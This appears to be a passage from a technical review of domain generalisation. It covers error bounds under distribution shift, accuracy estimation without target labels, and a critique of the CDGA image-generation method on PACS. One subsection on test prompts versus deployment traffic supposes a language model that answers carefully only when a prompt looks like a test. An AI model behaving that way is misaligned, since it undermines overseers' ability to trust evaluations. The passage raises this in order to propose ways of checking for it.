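Neither the classifier's answer nor the best possible answer can change inside this ball. For example, if the score is 2 and L = 4, the classifier's answer can't change within a distance of 0.5. If the true log-odds are 3 and L* = 10, the best possible answer can't change within 0.3. The radius is the smaller of the two, 0.3. The classifier's error on real data exceeds the lowest possible error by at most the share of real examples outside all the balls. This holds even when the two supports do not overlap.

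They prove another bound that uses the Wasserstein distance W directly. Up to a constant factor, the extra error on real data is at most

√(ε + rₙ + KW).

ε measures how badly the best classifier in the family fits the synthetic data, rₙ shrinks as the number n of synthetic examples grows, and K increases with L. A small L makes the distance matter less but also restricts what the classifier can learn, which raises ε. Odunlami and colleagues prefer the bound based on balls because the bound with these terms tends to be very pessimistic.

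Both bounds give a reason to expect closer data to help if the classifier is smooth enough. Ordinary training does not explicitly limit L, so we cannot tell from a measured distance alone how much closer data will help.

### The same distance can do different amounts of harm

The direction of a shift can matter more than its size. In another simulation, Odunlami and colleagues began with identical disks of real and synthetic points, each divided into two classes by a horizontal line, and gradually moved the synthetic disk away. When they moved it upwards, one class disappeared from the training set and the error jumped to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. At a shift of about 0.225, the best training runs were still as accurate as possible, while the worst were already no more accurate than guessing.

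Moving the disk sideways kept both classes in the training set. The median error stayed well below 50% even after the disks had separated completely, although results varied a lot between runs. A distance computed from inputs alone is the same for an upward move and an equal sideways move. A measure that included class frequencies would have detected the class that was missing after the upward move.

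Generating images can also change the object along with the style, and a distance between whole images does not separate these two changes. Yuan and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-9, which measures how much a classifier relies on backgrounds. Editing the training images raised accuracy on pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds from 71.9% to 77.7%. When they used masks to keep the objects intact and changed only the backgrounds, accuracy reached 80.6%.

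Yuan and colleagues' filtering results fit poorly with the view that generated images closer to the target give higher accuracy. They used CLIP to score how well each image matched its intended class and domain, then discarded the worst 10%, 25% or 50%. This should have removed many images that looked unlike the target, but it did not consistently improve accuracy. Filtering may have reduced variety, or the images that CLIP scores highly as sketches may differ from the sketches in PACS. Yuan and colleagues observed that the generated sketches looked different from the real ones, which may be why no method lowered FID to the real sketches by more than 4.4.

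Accuracy can change even when the generator's distribution does not. With photographs as the source, generating up to six images for each target domain raised accuracy by 1.5 points, and generating more lowered it again. The generator and prompts stayed the same, so the true distance between the generator's distribution and the target was constant, although FID estimated from a finite sample would still have changed.

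### How many points a correlation needs

PACS has only four domains, so a correlation across targets can establish very little. Yuan and colleagues also trained ConvNeXt-L, a larger network, with and without edited images. Its accuracy on each target, averaged over the three possible sources, can be compared with the FIDs above.

| Target | FID with ERM | Fall in FID with edited images | Accuracy with ERM | Gain from edited images |
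|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 264.2 | 14.1 | 68.8% | 18.5 |
| Cartoon | 221.7 | 11.6 | 60.4% | 22.3 |
| Photo | 311.7 | 14.8 | 82.1% | 14.2 |
| Sketch | 358.0 | 3.7 | 66.5% | 6.6 |

With ERM, cartoons have the lowest FID and the lowest accuracy, while photographs have the second-highest FID and the highest accuracy. The correlation between FID and accuracy is +0.44, but it would be negative if a smaller distance went with higher accuracy. Photographs may be easier for a network pretrained on photographs. However, the fall in FID and the gain in accuracy have a correlation of +0.72, as we would expect if reducing the distance improved accuracy.

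Neither figure is good evidence. If two unrelated quantities follow normal distributions, a correlation computed from four independent points is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The correlation must therefore be stronger than 0.95, in either direction, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A correlation of 0.72 or stronger occurs by chance 28% of the time, and the usual approximate 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.79 to 0.99.

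| Independent points | Correlation needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.28 |

A significance test also requires the points to be independent. The experiment that added real domains one at a time had 12 points, but they were not independent, because they came from four targets and each training set included the domains from the previous one. In the comparison of FID with average accuracy, the correlation of −0.96 among the four augmented sets just passes the significance threshold, but the test is not valid because the sets share the same real images and fall into two pairs.

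Researchers can get more data points by making many training sets for the same target, as Jung and colleagues did with about 300 sets of generated text. Comparing sets within one target also keeps the target's difficulty constant. But 50 training sets tested on sketches can establish a relationship only for sketches. Researchers also need many targets to show that the relationship holds for new kinds of target.

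Choosing the measure after seeing the accuracies makes a false positive more likely. If a researcher tries six distances in two embeddings, and the 12 results are independent, the chance that at least one passes the 5% significance threshold by luck is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. In practice, the distances overlap in what they measure, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

A narrow range of distances can hide a real relationship. The average FIDs of the four augmented PACS sets differ by only 1.0, so small sampling errors could change their order. If half the variation in measured FID were random error, a true correlation of −0.9 would be measured as about −0.64 on average. Stylisation raised FID on CIFAR-10 from 2.5 to 52, far more than sampling error could explain, but it also changed texture and variety.

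## What can be measured when target data are unavailable during training

Most of the distances and correlations discussed so far require images from the target, which a domain generalisation method is not allowed to use. What can still be measured depends on whether researchers know nothing about the target, have a description of it in words, or have unlabelled examples from it.

### Source domains as stand-in targets

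Without target data, researchers can still measure distances between the source domains. If sketches are the target in PACS, they can measure the distances between photographs and paintings, photographs and cartoons, and paintings and cartoons. These distances show how much the sources differ from each other, but not how far they are from sketches.

Researchers can also treat each source in turn as a stand-in target, as in one of DomainBed's model-selection rules. They can then measure the stand-in's distance from the other sources and the method's gain on it. The average gain across the stand-ins is a forecast of the gain on the real target.

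The ConvNeXt-L results from Yuan and colleagues can be used to check such forecasts. For sketches, the forecast below is the average over the six source-target pairs that involve only photographs, paintings and cartoons. The actual figure, given earlier, is the average over the three pairs with sketches as the target.

| Real target | ERM accuracy, forecast | ERM accuracy, actual | Gain, forecast | Gain, actual |
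|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 80.2% | 66.5% | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| Photo | 67.5% | 82.1% | 16.7 | 14.2 |
| Art | 64.6% | 68.8% | 18.2 | 18.5 |
| Cartoon | 65.4% | 60.4% | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The forecasts of plain accuracy are off by up to 15 points because photographs are easier than the other domains and sketches are harder than most. The forecasts of the gain are within 4 points and rank the targets correctly.

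Some of that agreement arises because classifiers trained on sketches, which gained 38 points on average, count towards both gain columns for every target except sketches. The forecasts for the other three targets hardly differ, although the actual gains range from 14 to 22 points. The forecasts were also not strictly blind to the target, because the added images included versions in the style of the domain treated here as the real target.

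Even when the target comes from the same pool of domains as the sources, it may be harder than any of them. If the four PACS domains were random draws from one pool, the target would have a 25% chance of being the hardest. A benchmark would need 19 source domains to reduce that chance to 5%.

### Targets near a mixture of the sources

A more precise assumption is that the target lies close to some mixture of the sources. Suppose first that it is exactly such a mixture, with a share wᵢ of its labelled examples coming from source i. If a classifier's error on source i is εᵢ, its target error is Σ wᵢεᵢ, which cannot exceed its error on the worst source. If the target is instead a total variation distance γ from the nearest mixture, counting labels as part of each example, the limit is

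max εᵢ + γ.

For example, a classifier with errors of 3%, 5% and 8% on three sources has a target error of at most 18% if γ is 0.1.

The largest distance between any two sources is also the largest possible distance between two mixtures of them, so it measures how widely the mixtures can vary. But γ depends on the target, so it cannot be measured from the sources alone. When the target is sketches, γ is probably close to 1, because a good domain classifier could separate sketches from any mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons. It might be smaller in an embedding that discards colour and texture, and the limit would then apply to classifiers that use that embedding.

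### Training against every distribution within a fixed distance

Distributionally robust optimisation makes no reference to particular domains. It chooses the classifier f with the lowest loss on the worst distribution Q within a distance r of the source S:

min over f of max over Q with D(Q, S) ≤ r of E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)].

The choice of distance D affects whether robust training can favour a different classifier from ERM. Suppose D is total variation over labelled examples and the loss counts mistakes. The worst permitted distribution then moves probability r from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. Every classifier's worst-case error is its source error plus r, up to a maximum of 1, so robust training ranks classifiers as ERM does.

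Under the Wasserstein distance the ranking can change, sometimes for the worse. In the running example, the source has mean 0, the target has mean 2 and the label is "positive" above 1. A radius of 2 seems natural because the target inputs are that far from the source. This radius also permits a dataset on which the correct classifier is always wrong, because moving every source example just past the correct cut-off, with its label unchanged, takes an average move of only 1.17. If examples keep their labels, a classifier that always answers "negative" is wrong on only about 16% of them, however they move. Robust training would therefore choose that classifier, which would mislabel 84% of the real target.

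*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this general weakness over-pessimism. GroupDRO is less pessimistic because it optimises only for the worst mixture of the source domains, which is always the hardest single source. It does not protect against a target outside those mixtures. In either case, someone has to decide how far the target might be from the sources, and source data cannot determine this.

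### Why some assumption about the target is unavoidable

For example, suppose there are only two possible pictures, A and B. The source contains only A, which shows a horse, and the target contains only B, which could show a horse or a giraffe. The training data are identical in both cases, so any given training method produces the same classifier in both, and its label for B must be wrong in at least one. Guessing between the two labels at random would be wrong half the time in either case. Neither more copies of A nor unlabelled copies of B would help.

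Each picture has one fixed label within each world, so this is covariate shift, usually considered the benign kind of shift. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied which assumptions make learning possible from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. According to Odunlami and colleagues' summary of the result, covariate shift alone is not enough to guarantee learning on the target.

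Two further assumptions in that work are that the input distributions are close and that some classifier in the family does well on both domains. The first limits how much a wrong answer on B can matter. In the example, if B made up only a tenth of the target and A the rest, a wrong answer on B would lower target accuracy by at most 10 points. What the second rules out depends on the family. If the family contained only classifiers that give A and B the same label, the second assumption would rule out the giraffe. If it contained every possible classifier, one would do well in either world, so the assumption would rule out nothing.

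Deep networks are flexible enough to resemble the second family, yet they often label sketches correctly after training on photographs. Odunlami and colleagues point out that the architecture, starting weights and optimisation method determine which of the equally good classifiers training produces. Those choices and pretraining act as an unstated assumption about the target.

Unlabelled target data can still help when the necessary assumptions hold. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of these examples can be unlabelled target data, and the labelled source set does not need to be larger than in ordinary learning.

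### A target described only in words

An image generator can produce substitute target data from a description alone, as in the PACS experiments of Yuan and colleagues. The writer of their handcrafted prompts saw only the benchmark's descriptions of its domains, not the target images.

The generated sketches did not match those in PACS, either visually or by FID. Yuan and colleagues attribute the mismatch to biases in how the benchmark's images were collected and in the generator's training data, so the word "sketch" can mean something different in each.

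In a further experiment, they trained classifiers on all three remaining domains, with and without edited images. Adding edited images raised accuracy from 73.9% to 79.2% on sketches, from 80.0% to 87.5% on paintings and from 76.3% to 85.2% on cartoons, but lowered it slightly on photographs, from 96.3% to 95.8%. Classifiers trained on the target domain itself scored above 99%, though they seem to have been tested on images from their own training set. Relative to those scores, which may therefore be too high, the edited images closed about a fifth of the gap for sketches and nearly two-fifths for paintings and cartoons. The mismatch may explain the smaller gain on sketches, but sketches could also be harder to imitate by editing, because editing starts from a picture with colour and shading.

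The distance from the source data to the generated sketches can be measured before any target data are available. However, it depends on how the generator renders sketches, so it could overestimate or underestimate the shift to the real target.

The description is also information about the target, because someone would choose the prompt "a sketch" only if they knew or guessed that the classifier would be used on sketches. A comparison with ERM is fairer if ERM training also uses this information, for instance by including photographs reduced to grey outlines.

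This information seems to have helped little on average. Leaving the target out of the prompts barely changed average accuracy on PACS, and on NICO++ accuracy was 71.1% with the target's description and 70.9% without it. But ERM scored 70.0% on NICO++, so the method gained only 1.1 points even with the description, and a large drop without it was unlikely.

More detailed descriptions did not help much either. With ResNet-50 on PACS, minimal prompts gave 76.4% and handcrafted ones, such as "a charcoal sketch", gave 77.9%. Textual inversion, which learns a description from example images instead of using words, gave 77.3%.

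Some targets are hard to describe in words. Differences between tissue images from two hospitals have no everyday names, so Yuan and colleagues tried to learn them from four target images by textual inversion, but the generator failed to produce realistic tissue. It also did badly on close-up photographs of wheat, apparently because the wheat pictures in its training data showed the crop from other angles.

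### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled target images

With unlabelled target images, we can compute all the distances that ignore labels and estimate the classifier's accuracy on those images. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) is one of the simplest ways to estimate this accuracy. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen class.

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy and confidence on held-out source images. Suppose it is right about 900 of 1,000.
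2. Find the confidence that exactly 900 of those images exceed, say 0.62.
3. Count the target images above the same threshold. If 700 of 1,000 exceed it, the estimated target accuracy is 70%.

This works if confidence falls in step with accuracy. If the classifier is confidently wrong on unfamiliar images, the estimate will be too high.

Another approach is to look for the worst plausible outcome. Disagreement discrepancy, or Dis² (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023), replaces the unknown correct labels with the predictions of a second classifier, called a critic. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) describes this method and improves it.

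1. Start with the trained classifier and record its predictions on source and target images.
2. Train the critic to agree with those predictions on the source and to disagree with them as often as possible on the target.
3. Subtract the critic's rate of disagreement on the source from its rate on the target.
4. Add the result to the classifier's source error, along with an allowance for sampling error.

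Suppose the source error is 5% and the critic disagrees on 3% of source images and 25% of target images. The discrepancy is 22 percentage points, and adding it to the source error gives a limit of 27% on the target error. With 5,000 images from each domain, the sampling allowance at 99% confidence adds 4.8 points, so the estimated target accuracy is at least 68%.

Dis² resembles the older bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, but one of the two classifiers it compares is always the one under study, so it is usually more useful. Dis² assumes that the critic shows at least as much disagreement with that classifier as the correct labels would.

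Mishra and Liu noticed that the critic's two training objectives conflict where source and target overlap. There, the critic is trained both to agree and to disagree on similar images, which may make it needlessly pessimistic. Their method, overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD), trains a domain classifier to estimate the probability that each target image came from the target, and multiplies the reward for disagreeing on that image by this probability. An image with a probability of 0.1 counts a tenth as much as one with a probability of 1.

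They tested the methods on image benchmarks and one benchmark of online comments. These results are for networks trained without aligning the domains. Dis² and ODD here use the classifier's logits, the raw class scores it converts into probabilities.

| Method | Average error, in points | Estimates that did not exceed true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% |
| Confidence optimal transport (COT) | 7.0 | 25% |
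| Dis² | 15.3 | 99% |
| ODD | 11.9 | 93% |
| Dis², no sampling allowance | 10.0 | 68% |
| ODD, no sampling allowance | 9.4 | 49% |

COT estimates accuracy from the Wasserstein distance between the predicted class probabilities on the target and the class labels in the source. An unbiased estimator should underestimate accuracy about half the time. ATC and COT do so less often, so they are generally too optimistic. Dis² and ODD are designed to give cautious estimates. ODD's estimates are closer to the true accuracy than those of Dis², but somewhat less reliable.

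ODD is less dependable for networks trained to align source and target embeddings. Alignment can make the domains overlap by discarding information that the classifier needs, and the overlap then leads ODD to overestimate accuracy. It overestimated accuracy in 27% of cases with aligned networks, by an average of 7.4 points, compared with 7% of cases and 2.9 points for the other networks.

*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) replaces ATC's single threshold with a map of where the classifier tends to be right. It also uses logits rather than probabilities, because converting logits into probabilities loses information. For instance, the logits (5, 3) and (2, 0) give identical probabilities.

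1. ALSA places reference points, called anchors, among the logits of held-out source images. Each has a position, a positive or negative strength and a range.
2. It adjusts the anchors until their combined influence predicts which of those images the classifier labels correctly.
3. It uses the anchors to give each target image a probability of being correct. An image far from every anchor gets the probability of a random guess.
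4. The average of these probabilities is the estimated accuracy.

The average errors, in points, were as follows. Waterbirds contains birds on land and water backgrounds, and Office-31 contains objects from three domains.

| Target | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (a reproduction of CIFAR-10) | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
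| ImageNet-V2 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Waterbirds | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| MNIST-M | 13.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Office-31 | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |

ALSA avoids the very large errors, but ATC or COT does better on the corrupted images and ImageNet-V2. The case for using logits instead of probabilities is also less clear than it seems. ALSA keeps some information that is lost when logits are converted to probabilities, but it compares logits by the angle between them, so it treats (5, 3) and (10, 6) alike, although they give different probabilities.

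Errors of this size matter when choosing a method. The 5.5-point gain on sketches in the opening example was smaller than ATC's average error in Mishra and Liu's tests. The errors in two classifiers' estimated accuracies on the same target may partly cancel, so the estimated difference between them could be more accurate than either estimate, but these experiments did not test that.

### How well the estimates rank models

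Yu and colleagues compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies, rather than the error in points, and counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7. Among the methods below, agreement uses how often pairs of models make the same prediction, and neighbourhood invariance uses how often a prediction stays the same after small changes to the image.

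| Dataset | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 9 |
| NICO++ | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 9 |
| PACS | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 5 |
| DomainNet | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 2 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 2 |
| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | 1 |

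Most methods did well on the synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, the main test sets in earlier studies, but much less well on many natural shifts. The results on Camelyon17 fit Miller and colleagues' finding that source accuracy is a poor predictor of target accuracy on that dataset. Estimates based on agreement between models depend on a similar relationship.

On CelebA, the target consists of blond men, while most blond people in the training data are women. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models label these men "not blond" with high confidence, which would cause errors in any method that relies on confidence. They also suggest that the methods do well on NICO++ because its shift is mostly in the inputs. Both explanations are plausible, but Yu and colleagues did not test either one by varying only the type of shift.

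A separate test on PACS is more relevant to measuring gains from generalisation methods. The average rank correlation across the ten estimation methods was 0.55 for models trained with ERM and between 0.57 and 0.62 for models trained with four generalisation methods, so estimation works about as well on both. But Yu and colleagues ranked models only within each training method, and choosing a method requires comparing a model trained with ERM to one trained another way.

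### Why none of these methods can detect a pure concept shift

Every estimate above depends only on the source data, the trained models and the target inputs, so a change in the target labels alone cannot change the estimate.

If a classifier for a two-class task is right on 90% of the target data, it would be right on only 10% if every target label were reversed. An estimate of its accuracy made without target data would be the same in both cases, so its average error over the two cannot be below 40 points. For example, an estimate of 90% would be exact in the first case and 80 points too high in the second, while an estimate of 50% would be 40 points off in both.

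Dis² and ODD state the necessary assumption explicitly. Their general bound contains λ, the best joint error from the older theorem, and calculating λ requires target labels. Mishra and Liu therefore assume that a single correct labelling rule applies to both domains, which makes λ zero. ATC and ALSA similarly assume that the relationship between scores and correctness in the source also holds in the target. A few labelled target examples can test this assumption. If the estimated accuracy was 85% but the model scores 60% on 100 randomly chosen target examples, sampling error is very unlikely to explain the gap.

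### Test prompts and deployment traffic

For a language model, the source can be the prompts in a test set and the target the requests that people send after release. Developers who log those requests have unlabelled target inputs, and can train a domain classifier to distinguish them from test prompts. They can also use the language model itself as a domain classifier by asking it whether a prompt comes from a test.

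If a model labels 80% of test prompts and 30% of real requests as "test", its accuracy is 75% on equal numbers of each, and the total variation between the two sets is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A lower accuracy would not prove that the sets are similar, since a separately trained classifier might find differences that the model missed or did not report.

Researchers may instead report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random test prompt gets a higher "test" score than a random real request. AUC differs from accuracy. For the two bell curves with means 0 and 2, the best possible AUC is 0.92 and the best possible accuracy is 0.84.

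As with images, high accuracy could reflect a harmless difference, such as tidier punctuation in test prompts. The difference matters if the model's behaviour depends on it. For example, a model could answer carefully only when a prompt looks like a test, much as the classifier built by Odunlami and colleagues was right about synthetic images and wrong about real ones. Its test results would then poorly predict its behaviour in use, however small the distance between the two sets of prompts.

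To distinguish the two possibilities, developers could rewrite test prompts to resemble real requests without changing the task, then check whether the domain classifier's accuracy falls and whether the model's answers change. If the accuracy falls but the answers stay the same, the difference was probably harmless for that task.

### Choosing a method and explaining it afterwards

Target data may help explain a result as long as they did not influence the choice of method. Researchers therefore have to fix the method, the prompts, the hyperparameters and the rule for selecting a model before they measure anything on the target.

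Target data can easily influence training or model selection, even when no labels are used. Someone who generates three sets of images, measures each set's FID to the PACS sketches and trains on the closest set has used the target. So has someone who uses ATC on target images to choose between two trained classifiers. Both practices are legitimate in domain adaptation, but the resulting gain is not evidence of how the method would perform on an unseen domain.

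Information about the target can also pass from one study to the next. If a paper shows that its gain on sketches came from added outlines, and a later method adds more outlines based on that finding, the later method's design uses information about the target. PACS has been public since 2017, so few researchers can now choose a method for it without knowing about the target. A new domain, collected after the method is fixed, would give a cleaner test of both the gain and the explanation.

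## One gain examined: generated images between the domains of PACS

The rise from 79.3% to 84.8% on sketches is a useful test case because Hemati and colleagues measured the shift in four ways and tried several versions of their method. They attribute the gain to a smaller shift between domains. In a workshop version, *Leveraging Generative Foundation Models for Domain Generalization* (2024), Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues call this shift the main reason that ERM fails on new domains and argue that their method succeeds because it reduces the shift.

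### How the images were made

The method, Cross Domain Generative Augmentation (CDGA), extends vicinal risk minimisation. ERM learns only from the original training images, whereas vicinal risk minimisation treats each image as representing a small neighbourhood of similar ones, in practice by training on altered copies such as crops. Hemati and colleagues argue that these copies stay within their own domain, so they use a generator to produce images that lie between domains.

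Their generator was Stable Diffusion 1.4, with its default settings and no further training. It turns a photograph of a dog into a cartoon as follows.

1. It compresses the photograph into a smaller array of numbers and adds random noise.
2. It removes the noise in steps, guided by the prompt "a dog, cartoon, cartoonish".
3. It expands the result into a new picture, which keeps the label "dog".

Adding more noise lets the picture change more. With sketches as the target, one of the three new pictures made from each source image keeps the original's style. A variant, CDGA*, adds a fourth picture in the target's style, using the description "sketch drawing, black and white, less details" but no target images.

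Some domains are hard to describe in words. The domains of VLCS, for example, are all collections of photographs, so Hemati and colleagues used a modified generator that blends two images of the same class from different domains.

They also generated images without crossing domains. In two versions the generator used only text, which named the class in one and both the class and the domain in the other. In a third, it started from a source image and its class label.

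### Plots, near-duplicates and diversity shift

All of their shift measurements use images from the target, so they can only help to explain the result afterwards.

Hemati and colleagues used CLIP to embed real images from all four domains and images generated from paintings, then plotted the embeddings with t-SNE. In the plot for dogs, sketches generated from paintings lie between the real paintings and the real sketches, and the plots for most other classes look similar. However, t-SNE does not preserve distances. CDGA also leaves generated sketches out of training when sketches are the target, so the model that scored 84.8% was trained without the images that appear to fill this gap.

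A real image counted as having a near-duplicate if the cosine similarity between its CLIP embedding and that of at least one generated image exceeded 0.95. Some sketches had near-duplicates among pictures generated from other domains, and describing the target in the prompt produced more of them. The generator can therefore come close to individual target images, but this doesn't show that the near-duplicates caused the gain. A larger generated set also has more chances of producing a match. Stable Diffusion itself uses a CLIP text encoder to process prompts, so measuring similarity with an unrelated network would be a more independent check.

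They then used Ye and colleagues' method to estimate diversity shift, the part of a shift due to features that occur in only one dataset. Both CDGA and CDGA* reduced it. This is the most direct evidence that the training data moved towards the target, but Hemati and colleagues treat diversity shift as equivalent to total variation, and the two can behave very differently. Suppose 30% of target images have a feature that the source lacks. If one training image in 1,000 now has it, diversity shift falls by 0.15 because the feature occurs in both datasets, while total variation falls by at most 0.001.

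### Hessian difference and transferability

The remaining measurement concerns the classifier's head, the last layer, which turns an embedding into class scores. Let L_D(θ) be the average loss on domain D when the head has parameters θ. The Hessian H_D is the matrix of second derivatives of L_D with respect to θ, and it describes how sharply the loss curves as θ changes.

The Hessian matters because of transferability, which Zhang and colleagues defined in 2021. A source is transferable to a target if every head that is nearly optimal on the source is also nearly optimal on the target. If Γ is the set of heads nearly optimal on the source, and L_S* and L_T* are the lowest source and target losses within Γ, the transfer measure is

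max over θ in Γ of [L_T(θ) − L_T*] − [L_S(θ) − L_S*].

*Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* shows that, apart from smaller terms, this is at most

½r²‖H_T − H_S‖,

where r is the greatest distance from the best head to any other head considered, and the norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector. The proof approximates each loss near its minimum by a quadratic and subtracts one from the other.

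Suppose a head has a single parameter whose best value is the same in both domains, and the Hessian is 2 on the source and 6 on the target. Moving the parameter 0.1 from its best value raises the source loss by ½ × 2 × 0.01 = 0.01 and the target loss by ½ × 6 × 0.01 = 0.03. The difference is 0.02, which equals the bound.

The link between Hessian difference and target loss depends mostly on the assumption that the same head is best in both domains. If both Hessians are 2 but the head's best value in the target domain is 1 away from its best value in the source domain, the Hessian difference is zero, yet the best source head has a target loss 1 above the minimum.

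With the usual cross-entropy loss, the head's Hessian doesn't depend on the labels either, only on the embeddings and the predicted probabilities. For two classes, one of its entries is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. Suppose a network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9 on every source image and 0.7 on every target image. The entry is then 0.09 for the source and 0.21 for the target, a difference of 0.12. If training raises the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.95, the difference falls to 0.04, whether or not the predictions are right.

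Hemati and colleagues tracked the Hessian difference between sketches and each source domain during training. The difference was smaller with CDGA and CDGA* than with ERM for all three sources. But each method trains a different network, with its own embeddings and confidence, so the smaller difference may result from better training rather than from closer datasets.

Reducing the difference directly is a better test of whether it matters. *Understanding Hessian Alignment* proposed two methods, HGP and Hutchinson, that penalise differences in gradients and Hessians between source domains. Both were tested on PACS with three rules for choosing a model, and five of the six results were below ERM. Under source validation, for example, HGP scored 84.7% and Hutchinson 83.9%, against 85.5% for ERM. On a version of Colored MNIST where the link between colour and label reverses, Hutchinson reached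 74.0% and ERM 14.0%. Matching Hessians therefore seems to help with some shifts, but it did not produce a gain like CDGA's on PACS. The test is indirect, because aligning the sources with each other may not align them with sketches.

Later theory relaxes some of the assumptions. In *Moment Alignment*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) point out that a head that is best in every domain generally does not exist unless the features have been trained or processed to allow one. They also derive a bound that needs no target data. If the target is a mixture of the source domains, the transfer measure is at most half its largest value between any two sources. They consider this a mild assumption, because a mixture of enough bell curves can approximate any smooth distribution. In PACS, though, the three sources are fixed, and the sketches are not a mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons.

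### Generating images with and without crossing domains

If filling the gaps between domains causes the gain, pictures that cross domains should help more than pictures that don't. These are the average accuracies over the four PACS targets:

| Added images | Source validation | One source held out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 85.5 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| From text giving the class | 86.1 | 83.7 | 87.3 |
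| From text giving the class and its own domain | 85.9 | 84.6 | 87.5 |
| From a source image and its class | 87.5 | 86.5 | 89.5 |
| Across domains, guided by edges | 86.8 | 79.2 | 87.8 |
| Across domains (CDGA) | 88.5 | 86.8 | 89.6 |
| Across domains and towards the target (CDGA*) | 89.5 | 88.4 | 90.4 |

CDGA beats the two text-only versions by 2.1 to 3.1 points. Hemati and colleagues conclude that CDGA consistently outperforms within-domain generation because it interpolates between domains. But CDGA also starts from a source image, which the text-only versions do not, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of interpolation.

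The within-domain version that starts from a source image and its class is a closer match to CDGA. CDGA's advantage over it is 1.0 point under source validation, which is not large relative to the margins of error. The advantage shrinks to 0.3 with one source held out and to 0.1 under the oracle, where within-domain generation achieves 2.8 of CDGA's 2.9-point gain over ERM. On average over PACS, most of the benefit may therefore come from generating variation around real images, whichever domain the generated images fall in.

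Crossing domains is not sufficient for a gain. The edge-guided version also crosses domains, but it is less accurate than within-domain generation from images under all three rules. With one source held out, it is 3.8 points below ERM, although that result has a margin of error of 3.6.

The results on VLCS are harder to interpret. The main results give 77.9% for the blended images with one source held out, against 77.2% for ERM. In the paper's detailed results for that rule, the corresponding row averages 80.3% and is labelled as generation from class labels in text. That would mean text naming only the class beat a method designed to cross domains. The main and detailed averages for VLCS also disagree under the other two rules, by 0.7 and 1.4 points, so this is weak evidence.

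### Unequal training sets

CDGA had more training images than the methods it was compared with. For each source image, it adds b new images in each of n source styles, which makes the training set bn + 1 times as large. In the main tests b was 1, and PACS has three source domains, so the set became four times as large. CDGA* made it five times as large. With sketches as the target, ERM trained on 6,062 images, CDGA on 24,248 and CDGA* on 30,310. If within-domain generation made one image per source image, as its description suggests, its training set had only 12,124.

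To study the effect of size, Hemati and colleagues varied b with ResNet-18, starting from either random weights or weights pretrained on ImageNet.

| New pictures per image and style (b) | Size relative to source | Random start, source validation | Pretrained, source validation | Pretrained, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 66.1 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| 2 | 7 times | 70.2 | 87.4 | 89.0 |
| 3 | 10 times | 71.8 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
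| 4 | 13 times | 73.9 | 88.4 | 89.2 |

More pictures clearly helped the network with random starting weights, raising its accuracy by 7.8 points. The distribution changed only a little, because the generated share of the training set rose from 75% to 92%, which limits the total variation between the smallest and largest mixtures to at most 0.17. The effect of size is still not quite separate from that of variety, because a larger sample from the same generator contains more distinct pictures.

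With pretraining, the larger sets added 1.4 points under source validation and almost nothing under the oracle. The table starts at four times the source size, so it does not show how much accuracy rises between two and four times, the range in which CDGA and within-domain generation probably differ. A one-point rise in that range would account for all of CDGA's advantage under source validation.

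Another experiment on Office-Home had a similar problem. Generating more pictures for rare classes, so that every class in every domain had about the same number, raised accuracy from 68.2% to 69.9%. This balanced the classes but also enlarged the training set.

Source validation also selects models differently for each method, because the published code pools the real and generated images of each source domain before DomainBed sets aside its validation data. The validation set for CDGA therefore consists mostly of generated images, and an image in it may have a near-copy in the training set. With CDGA*, the validation set even includes generated sketches. The validation accuracies therefore can't show whether CDGA improves accuracy everywhere. Testing that would require real source images that neither the classifier nor the generator had used.

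### The effect of describing the target

CDGA* comes close to a direct test of the closeness view, because it adds pictures in the target's own style. On average it raises accuracy by another point. The results for each target, under source validation, are less uniform:

| Target | ERM | CDGA | CDGA* | Change from adding the target's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 84.7 | 89.1 | 89.7 | +0.6 |
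| Cartoon | 80.8 | 82.5 | 86.6 | +4.1 |
| Photo | 97.2 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 0.0 |
| Sketch | 79.3 | 84.8 | 84.3 | −0.5 |

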